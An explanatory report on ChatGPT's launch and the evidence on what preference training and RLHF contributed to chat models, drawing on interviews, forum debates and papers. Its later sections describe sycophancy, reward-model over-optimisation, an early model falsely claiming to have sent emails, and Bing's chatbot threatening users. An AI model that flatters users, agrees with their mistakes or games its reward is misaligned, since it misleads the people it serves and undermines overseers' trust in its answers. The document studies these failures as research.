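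The preparations for release also suggest the team saw ChatGPT as a small step. They spent much of the last two weeks red-teaming the model, or trying to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses. But Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that they didn't think of it as "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already available. Schulman said they decided to release it after limited tests suggested it was somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

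### The launch and the staff's predictions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and a few tweets from Altman, who called it "an early demo". The company described it as a "low-key research preview". The Atlantic, as quoted in Willison (2023), reported that many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch.

OpenAI staff had guessed how many people would use ChatGPT. The Verge reports an internal poll in which most predictions were between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. The Atlantic describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two reports may describe the same event. These guesses are better evidence of surprise than anything the builders said afterwards, because staff made them before they knew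 the result.

ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, 20 times the top of the usual range in the poll and 10 times the highest bet. Altman similarly said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth as much of everything.

The company's behaviour fits the predictions too. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would not have released it just before a holiday if he had expected a big success. He had planned to come back after the break and see what people wanted from an assistant. Instead, users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Brockman recalled that even the login system could not handle the traffic, and that engineers had to replace the inefficient software running the model with faster code the research side already had.

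In December, Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users. Roose reports that Altman asked Brockman to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such fast growth. By early February, two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Some news reports put the number of users at 100 million. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers the 30 million figure more reliable because the higher one came from a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions.

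### Earlier surprises about the method

Some RLHF results from before ChatGPT were also surprising, but they concerned how well the training worked, and there is weaker evidence that they surprised the people involved.

One surprise was the low cost of human feedback in the 2017 experiments. Christiano recalls that other researchers had expected it to be too expensive, and the result would have surprised them more than it surprised him. His recollection is the main evidence of what they expected.

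Another surprise came in 2022, when labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The researchers had published no prediction of this result, but it probably surprised them less than it did their readers, since several of them had already seen something similar in the 2020 work on summaries.

The third is that training on some tasks improved behaviour on others, as when InstructGPT followed instructions in French. When Patel asked for evidence of this kind of transfer, Schulman said that a model fine-tuned as an assistant only in English will usually behave well in Spanish too, and also that one fine-tuned only on text will behave reasonably when given images.

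Schulman recalls that during early work on ChatGPT, the model would claim that it had sent an email or called a car for the user, which it could not do. The team added a small number of examples, perhaps 30, in which the assistant explained that it lacked an ability. After training on these and all the other data, the model also stopped claiming many abilities the examples had not covered.

Schulman gave the number from memory, and OpenAI published no test of the effect. The example is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, since Schulman did not say whether the data consisted of demonstrations or comparisons. But it does illustrate something the builders learned about the method before launch. Schulman recalled getting excited when he realised that simple training could greatly reduce faults, such as blatantly making things up, that many people considered built into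 language models.

### Why ChatGPT caught on

In March 2023, Leike told Heaven that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. Schulman said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and Leike said customers had been able to use the same basic models through the API for almost a year. OpenAI had also released another instruction-following model shortly before ChatGPT. Schulman thought adding a chat interface to that model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, although it was less factual and worse at recognising its own limits. ChatGPT's popularity therefore probably came from how people used it and who could use it.

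The conversational format helped because users could correct the model or ask for more instead of writing a perfect request the first time. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI wanted to build a chat product partly because developers had already been chatting with its models in the Playground. He also thought young people would like the format because they spend so much time texting.

But a chat window alone was not enough to attract much interest. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference that year to almost no reaction. These failures don't show how much the chat format mattered, because BlenderBot used a different model and the public couldn't try the conference demonstration at home.

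Free access must also have mattered. Few people would have paid to try a kind of product they had never used, and OpenAI had aimed its earlier models at developers. Altman said each conversation cost the company a few cents in computing. OpenAI never tested how many people would have used ChatGPT if they had to pay, because it kept the free version when it introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. Price alone can't explain the public's enthusiasm, since OpenAI's testers had not paid either, and some may have received money.

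Schulman suggested to Manke that ChatGPT might have been "slightly above threshold" for accuracy, meaning that it was just accurate enough for people to find it useful. Meta's Galactica gives this explanation some support, since Meta took it offline after three days, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it had generated false research. But ChatGPT's builders worried most about the facts it invented, and Fedus said that it couldn't even do arithmetic. OpenAI has never published the tests that Schulman mentioned, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT had crossed such a threshold.

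Accuracy is also unlikely to explain why people came to ChatGPT in its first five days. They could see at once that it wrote fluently, but they needed time or expertise to find its errors. Altman made a similar point in January 2023, saying that such systems are impressive in a first demonstration but show their weaknesses after a hundred tries. Better accuracy may have mattered more in keeping users than in attracting them.

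Word of mouth is the explanation for ChatGPT's success that best fits the evidence. The friends and family who tested it had a similar chat interface and a version of the model from the same year, but most didn't become daily users. Brockman said testers didn't know what to talk about. After the release, users quickly had it debug code, write a recipe and draft an episode of *Seinfeld*, and Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots. Each one publicized the chatbot and gave people an idea for using it. Schulman told Manke he thought this feedback was part of the reason for ChatGPT's success.

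A private test with 50 people could show how many testers came back each day, but it could hardly have measured how many strangers would try the chatbot after seeing what someone else had done with it. If millions of people tried it and 10% used it daily, as in the test, the daily audience would still be large. The test is only a rough guide to public use, because the testers were people the team knew and the model improved before its release. Word of mouth also depended on the conversational format, which gave people something worth showing, and on free access, which made the chatbot easy for others to try.

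### What the builders misjudged

The builders' explanation for their poor predictions became more specific after OpenAI announced GPT-4. When Heaven interviewed them in early 2023, before that announcement, Agarwal said only that people who work on these models all the time forget how surprising they can be to others. Schulman later told Manke that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT because they had a much stronger model, and Altman said the same in 2025. In 2026, Brockman described his "prediction error" as failing to see that people would love GPT-3.5, because whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only the flaws in the old one.

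This explanation is credible, even though the clearest statements of it came later. Roose had already reported in February 2023 that some employees thought a chatbot based on an old model might seem boring, because they used the latest systems every day. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the friends and family who tried the chatbot weren't very excited either, and they had presumably not used GPT-4. The staff had therefore misjudged how the model would look to newcomers, and the lukewarm test gave them no reason to reconsider.

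The accounts of surprise might also be exaggerated, since a modest experiment that becomes an accidental hit makes a good story and makes OpenAI look less responsible for the race among AI companies that followed. But Brockman admitted his doubts within two months of the launch and has described them similarly since. Altman says he expected ChatGPT to do well, though not nearly as well as it did.

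ChatGPT's builders were therefore surprised mainly by its reception. They had used the method on products for most of a year, and both Fedus and Leike told Heaven that ChatGPT was not a fundamental advance. Schulman went further in a later remark quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, saying that with full hindsight, a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. He thinks the hard part was knowing what to build. Nobody has shown that a small group could have done this, and OpenAI's own experiments in 2019 still produced summaries that mostly copied the text.

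Smaller things about the method did surprise them, such as how few examples it took to stop the model from claiming that it had sent emails. These discoveries made Schulman more optimistic about fixing language models, but they did not lead his colleagues to predict a large audience. OpenAI already knew from labellers' preferences that InstructGPT was a great improvement on GPT-3, but it had no comparable measure of how many people would want to use such a model once they could open a web page and type.

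## How much of the improvement came from preference training

ChatGPT's popularity is poor evidence of how much preference training improved the model, because OpenAI also changed the base model, the interface and the price. The best figure from OpenAI is InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over a model trained only on demonstrations, but it applies only to GPT-3 and one group of labellers. The other evidence comes from comparisons of OpenAI's released models, experiments at other laboratories, and open projects that publish scores after each stage of training.

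### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

During 2022, OpenAI's API offered two instruction-following models from the GPT-3.5 generation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, training the model to imitate demonstrations written by labellers and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. For text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI used PPO with a reward model. These descriptions come from OpenAI's index of its models for researchers, as summarised by readers in comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer janus.

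FeedME therefore used human judgement too, but only to choose which outputs the model should imitate. Leike told one of the readers that the rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If OpenAI had trained some of those models with PPO, text-davinci-002 learned indirectly from RLHF. Comparing the two models can show what PPO adds to imitating highly rated outputs, but it can't show the full value of human feedback.

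For most of 2022, outsiders thought that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. The InstructGPT paper used the name "InstructGPT" for models trained with PPO, and OpenAI used the same name for the models in its API. The only public hint was in the footnote to the January 2022 post, where OpenAI mentioned a slightly different training method and promised to describe it later. janus had spent months telling dozens of people about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF", such as its extreme confidence in one answer when many would do, and nobody had objected. After the correction, the behaviour was evidence that fine-tuning on highly rated outputs can also narrow a model's answers, or pass on a narrowness that earlier models already had.

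A later post, *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, accused the company of deceiving its readers. One reply argued that OpenAI had never explicitly said the models were the same, though its documentation made it easy to think so and the company did little to correct the mistake. The reply's account fits the record better, since the footnote did disclose a difference. But OpenAI used one name for two methods, which made the misunderstanding almost inevitable.

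The correction also changes the account of OpenAI's products. OpenAI had sold models trained on human feedback since January 2022, but the first one it documented as trained with PPO came out only two days before ChatGPT.

### How the two models compared

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on several tasks, including labeling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews, which could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's, and about as good as text-davinci-002's with examples. The older model could do the task, but users had to give it examples to show what they wanted.

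The newer model was also better at rhyme and metre. Judges preferred its explanations of its labels about 75% of the time in a sample of 100. Given the same prompts, it wrote summaries about 65% longer than those of text-davinci-002. When asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model.

The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022) gives an example in which the extra length was useful. A user planning a web application asked which backend frameworks were available and what their pros and cons were. text-davinci-002 named three and advised the user to pick one that suited the project. text-davinci-003 described Node.js, Django and Ruby on Rails, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Leike said at the time that people rated the new model's answers more highly, although it was not "fundamentally more capable" than the base model.

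These comparisons suggest a real, moderate improvement, but they are weak evidence about PPO in particular. OpenAI warned that its models might differ in their training data as well as their method, and it published no experiment that held the data fixed. Scale had an interest in the result because it had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, which it disclosed in its post. Most of its tests were small, and judges may have preferred some explanations because they were longer.

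### Christiano and Habryka on what RLHF contributed

In a January 2023 account of his work, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and developers could fix many obvious faults in cruder ways. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

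Christiano replied that there were several others. GPT-3.5 was much more capable than GPT-3, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, and anyone could easily try it. Most people had also not noticed how good language models had become since 2020, or even how good GPT-3 had been. He had seen comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 that suggested "real but modest effects", and thought ChatGPT would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues.

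Habryka identified this last claim as the main point of disagreement. He thought it would have been much harder to write demonstrations that controlled a chatbot's behaviour in detail, especially ones that stopped it from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought demonstrations gave developers finer control, though he agreed that they worked less well overall. He blamed the earlier chatbots' failures on weak base models. Another participant suggested a compromise, that RLHF helps modestly with producing good answers but more with avoiding bad ones. Companies may care more about avoiding bad answers when deciding whether to release a product.

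In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, code-named Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, a company could sell a chatbot trained with OpenAI's RLHF but not one trained with supervised training alone. Gwern added that a model's average scores on ordinary tasks reveal little about how it behaves when people try to provoke it.

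The case is suggestive because Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, so a weak base model can't explain its behaviour. But Microsoft had not published its training method, and Bing also read web pages, including some that users wrote to influence it. One participant pointed out that Bing often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even without RLHF. That suggests that Microsoft's supervised training was poor, so Bing may show only that poor supervised training works less well than good RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Bing with much worse failures than ChatGPT.

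They also disagreed about whether other people would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano was sure they would, and thought Schulman in particular would have built something equally good. Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF teams at organisations without close links to Christiano, and noted that the only other laboratory with an RLHF team before ChatGPT was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

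He had overlooked DeepMind. In September 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with RLHF. But this is weak evidence for Christiano's view, because the paper's senior author was Geoffrey Irving, his former colleague at OpenAI. Better evidence is the German and Israeli group that trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019. They had the idea independently, though they had no model like GPT-3 and no customers. Other companies would probably have adopted some form of preference training, but the early chat models came from a small network of people.

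### Whether the work sped up a race

Habryka's larger concern was that safety researchers had helped start a commercial race. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that at least half of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Habryka explained that he was counting all spending on AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano then said he could probably accept the figure, since it was an increase of only 2% to 5%.

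They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go disproportionately to companies trying to build AGI, and that ChatGPT might have greatly intensified the competition between Microsoft and Google. He also worried that regulation would be harder once both companies were committed. Neither man could measure any of this, so their estimates mostly reflect their different assumptions.

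Christiano gave several reasons for thinking his research had done little harm. He argued that language models were already much better than the public realised, and that people would have found this out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Holding back RLHF, in his view, would have hidden that progress for a while and made the eventual surprise more abrupt. He said that slowing AI down by making it less useful was like opposing improvements to the tax code so that people would keep hating taxes. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

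He conceded some points. He thought the best argument that the work had achieved little was that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF. He also thought there was a stronger case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train large language models than that RLHF itself had. That criticism would apply more to Amodei's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 than to the experiments on comparisons.

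Habryka's estimate depends on how much RLHF improved ChatGPT. If imitation alone would have produced nearly the same ChatGPT, most of the race would have happened without RLHF, however much ChatGPT sped it up.

### Tests at other laboratories

Anthropic's first assistant is the closest thing to a test of preference training without demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote a long prompt showing a polite and honest assistant, then trained models to behave as if that prompt were always present. Crowd workers chatted with the models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train models of up to 52 billion parameters with PPO.

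Crowd workers clearly preferred the models trained with RLHF to the ones that had learned only from the prompt. The training lowered the smaller models' scores on standard tests, but the larger models did as well as before or better, so the alignment tax that OpenAI had reported was not inevitable. However, the starting models had not been trained on a large set of human demonstrations, so the experiment can't show how much RLHF would have added to good supervised training.

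*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested fine-tuning without preference comparisons. Researchers at Meta and several universities fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. About three-quarters came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in its initial training and needs only a few examples to learn what style to answer in.

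They then had people compare LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models:

| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The comparison with Alpaca is the cleanest because both models started from the same base. Alpaca had learned from 52,000 examples, so the result shows that a few good demonstrations can beat many mediocre ones. LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, and LIMA's better base may have made up for its lack of preference training, although the result is often cited as evidence that RLHF is unnecessary. The researchers did not test how much preference training would improve LIMA. They also said that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak answer.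 Habryka expected RLHF to matter most in such cases.

Meta put most of its effort into comparisons. For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), it collected 27,540 demonstrations and more than 1.4 million human comparisons. The team stopped collecting demonstrations when the model's answers were about as good as the ones people wrote. In most of the training rounds that followed, the model generated several answers, a reward model picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. This resembles FeedME, with a reward model in place of the labellers' ratings. The team added PPO only in the last round.

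Some of Meta's team had preferred demonstrations at first, because each one contains more information than a comparison. They came to believe that comparisons were the main reason the model could write better than its labellers. Labellers vary in skill, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst answers as well as their best, but people who can't write an excellent answer can often recognise one. This is a good argument from people who had tried both methods, but it isn't a controlled result. Meta collected about 50 times as many comparisons as demonstrations, and did not report what spending the same money only on demonstrations would have achieved.

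Researchers have also tested whether the reinforcement learning itself matters by training on the same comparisons with different algorithms. Rafailov and colleagues found that people preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to PPO's 58% of the time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later found PPO ahead on a wider range of tasks, by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. But replacing poor preference data with good data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points, so the quality of the comparisons seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

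### Rewards that a program can check

Since 2024, developers have increasingly added a third stage of training that needs no reward model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, introduced it in its Tülu 3 models under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the result by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, running code against tests, or counting the paragraphs in a reply when the user asked for three. The model receives a fixed reward only if the attempt is correct.

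The institute's later Olmo 3 models use a version in which the model attempts each problem several times. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average for the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts at the same problem

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. This comparison between attempts replaces PPO's value function. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the software discards the group.

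*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that dropping the KL penalty from this stage did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. Dropping it would have been dangerous with the reward models of 2019 and 2020, which gave high scores to nonsense. A program that checks whether an answer equals 42 is harder to exploit, although programs can only check what someone has thought to test. For ordinary conversation, which offers nothing definite to check, Olmo 3's training still relied on another language model to score the answers.

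### What each stage adds

Both projects released their models after every stage, so we can see where the improvements came from. In the table below, the averages for Tülu 3 cover tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and safety. AlpacaEval is a chat test in which a language model judges whether an answer is better than a reference model's, with a correction for length. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Higher scores are better throughout.

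| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B, average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B, average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B, average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B, AlpacaEval | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B, safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
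| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |

In *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), preference training accounts for most of the improvement after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But more than half of the 70-billion-parameter model's gain comes from one test, AlpacaEval. Without it, preference training raised the average by about 1.8 points instead of 3.6. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, which may reward a pleasing style much as people do, and the test's length correction removes only one part of style. Lambert says this stage mainly boosts "chattiness", though it also improves other skills. Mathematics scores rose too, by 8.6 points on one test for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the gains went beyond style.

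A year later, RLVR had become much more important. Tülu 3 used it on roughly 10,000 prompts and gained about a point at most. Olmo 3 used more than 100,000 prompts for its "Think" models, which reason at length before answering. The developers extended the largest model's run from 750 steps to 2,300, and its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The extra training also brought the model's AlpacaEval score back down to exactly what it had been before preference training.

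Scores measured after each training stage can be misleading, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes this point and therefore compares five sequences of stages. Preference training may look more useful than it is if it comes before RLVR and produces easy gains that RLVR would have produced anyway.

Ettinger and colleagues tested this by leaving stages out. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model in four ways and averaged its scores on ten tests, none of them a chat test:

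| Training | Average |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 |

Preference training added 2.6 points when RLVR did not follow it and 2.2 when it did. The two stages therefore did mostly different things, although each figure comes from a single run and a difference of half a point is too small to mean much. Since the tests had definite answers, a judge's stylistic preferences can't explain the gain.

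Ettinger and colleagues also compared imitation with preference training using the same good answers for both, which the work on summaries and InstructGPT had not done. An early version of their model averaged 70.3. When they trained it to imitate answers by a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, its average fell to 64.5. When they instead paired each of those answers with one by the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B and used DPO to train the model to prefer the Qwen3 32B answer, its average rose to 72.9.

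The researchers suggest that the model had already learned from better examples, so it gained nothing from copying these, but that the contrast with a bad answer still showed it how to improve. This is the strongest evidence that a comparison can teach a model something that a demonstration can't, even when both contain the same good answer. The researchers assumed that the bigger model's answer was better without having anyone compare the two, so the result isn't evidence about human judgement.

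### Where the comparisons come from now

Human comparisons have almost disappeared from the open recipes. Language models wrote the answers in Tülu 3's 354,192 preference pairs, and another language model judged them. The Olmo 3 Think models used 200,000 prompts and the Qwen pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller non-reasoning Olmo 3 model used 125,000 pairs labeled on the assumption that a stronger model's answer is better, another 125,000 labeled by a GPT judge, and 10,000 from conversations of several turns. Two years before Olmo 3, Meta had paid for more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

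Some developers now use preference training to fix specific problems. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an Arabic-focused model that tended to get stuck repeating itself after SFT. A short round of preference training cut the rate from 13.8% to 1.2%, and the developers then moved on to program-checked rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that developers often skip preference training when they want a model to reason or carry out tasks, because it shapes taste well but is poor at improving correctness. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, credits good SFT with bringing out much of the model's capability and setting the baseline for reinforcement learning. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the same shift, from InstructGPT's single sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning to the large-scale reasoning training that became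 central in 2025.

Human preferences may still matter indirectly in the open projects, which learn from the outputs and judgements of models such as Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, whose developers had probably trained them on human preferences. The projects also have less money than the leading companies and more reason to avoid paying labellers. Lambert notes that models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training whose details their developers have not fully released. The share of human comparisons in the chat models that most people use is therefore unknown, although it is close to zero in the public recipes.

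## What went wrong when chat models were trained for approval

RLHF rewards a model for whatever its judges approve of. A comparison records which answer a judge chose but not why, so the model can learn to give long, confident or agreeable answers instead of correct ones. In 2019 this produced summaries that copied the opening of the text. In chat models it has produced flattery and wrong answers that are hard to spot. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this flattery and for any answer that agrees with users when the facts or good judgement warrant disagreement.

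### How a small bias changes the answer

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model can either correct it or agree with it. The reference model corrects it 70% of the time. On careful judgement, the correction deserves a score of 1.0 and the agreement 0.7, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges will prefer the correction 57% of the time. But the labellers slightly favour agreement, which raises its score by 0.4 to 1.1. They now choose the agreeing answer 52% of the time instead of 43%, a change in only about one judgement in ten.

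The formula for the best policy then shows how often it agrees with the mistake, depending on β, the strength of the KL penalty:

| β | With careful scores | With the labellers' bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 54% |
| 0.02 | under 0.001% | 98% |

With a strong penalty, the bias makes little difference. With a penalty of 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the policy goes from almost never agreeing to almost always agreeing, even though labellers barely prefer the agreeing answer. A real policy stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction. The arithmetic is the same if labellers are biased towards longer answers.

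Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. When many answers are possible, training increases agreement if the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(score/β) than the correcting ones, where β is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores. With a weak one, a few flattering answers with very high scores can outweigh all the rest.

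They also checked how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each question containing a mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, choosing from more answers increased flattery on those questions and reduced it on the rest, where the reward model already favoured the truth.

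### How real quality falls as training continues

In OpenAI's 2020 experiments on summaries, labellers' approval rose and then fell as a policy was trained harder against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to trace that curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

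They measured how far each policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly exploitation of the proxy reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about the best of 148 answers, and the whole gain is gone at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it by predicting results for up to 60,000.

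Bigger proxies had smaller values of b, so developers could train against them for longer. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

At any given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. In these experiments, it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings, but it suggests that a penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model without helping the policy distinguish real quality from apparent quality.

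Gao and colleagues connect the decline to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline alone. If those errors are normally distributed and vary as much as true quality does, half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, so quality should rise more slowly but never fall. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. They had seen InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

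This also explains why fresh comparisons help. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k rounds and training a new reward model for each adds b × d × log k to the final gold score.

Later work found similar patterns elsewhere. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for length in the training objective did not cure the problem and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K:

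gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K), roughly

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results closely. If it held exactly, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million would raise the greatest possible gain by only about 22%. The useful KL budget also grows slowly, by about 0.7 nats each time the data doubles.

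Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, like the 2020 curve, cannot reveal flaws in the judges' own preferences. If the judges like flattery, the gold score goes up as the flattery gets worse.

### Flattery in models and in the comparisons

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about an argument when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. When users responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants could identify who wrote each of 15 famous poems, but when a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, they often analysed it without correcting the error.

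The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's human comparisons. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

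Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 had a similar mixture of preferences. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive, flattering answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. These tests were demanding because the researchers had picked each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure also partly reflects a preference for more detailed answers.

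Two kinds of flattery increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but flattery was already present when that stage began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed up this point with three open model families, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a version after every stage. Averaging their results across the three families gives these sycophancy scores, in per cent:

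| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Validating the user when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The big increases came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for the problem in all their training data.

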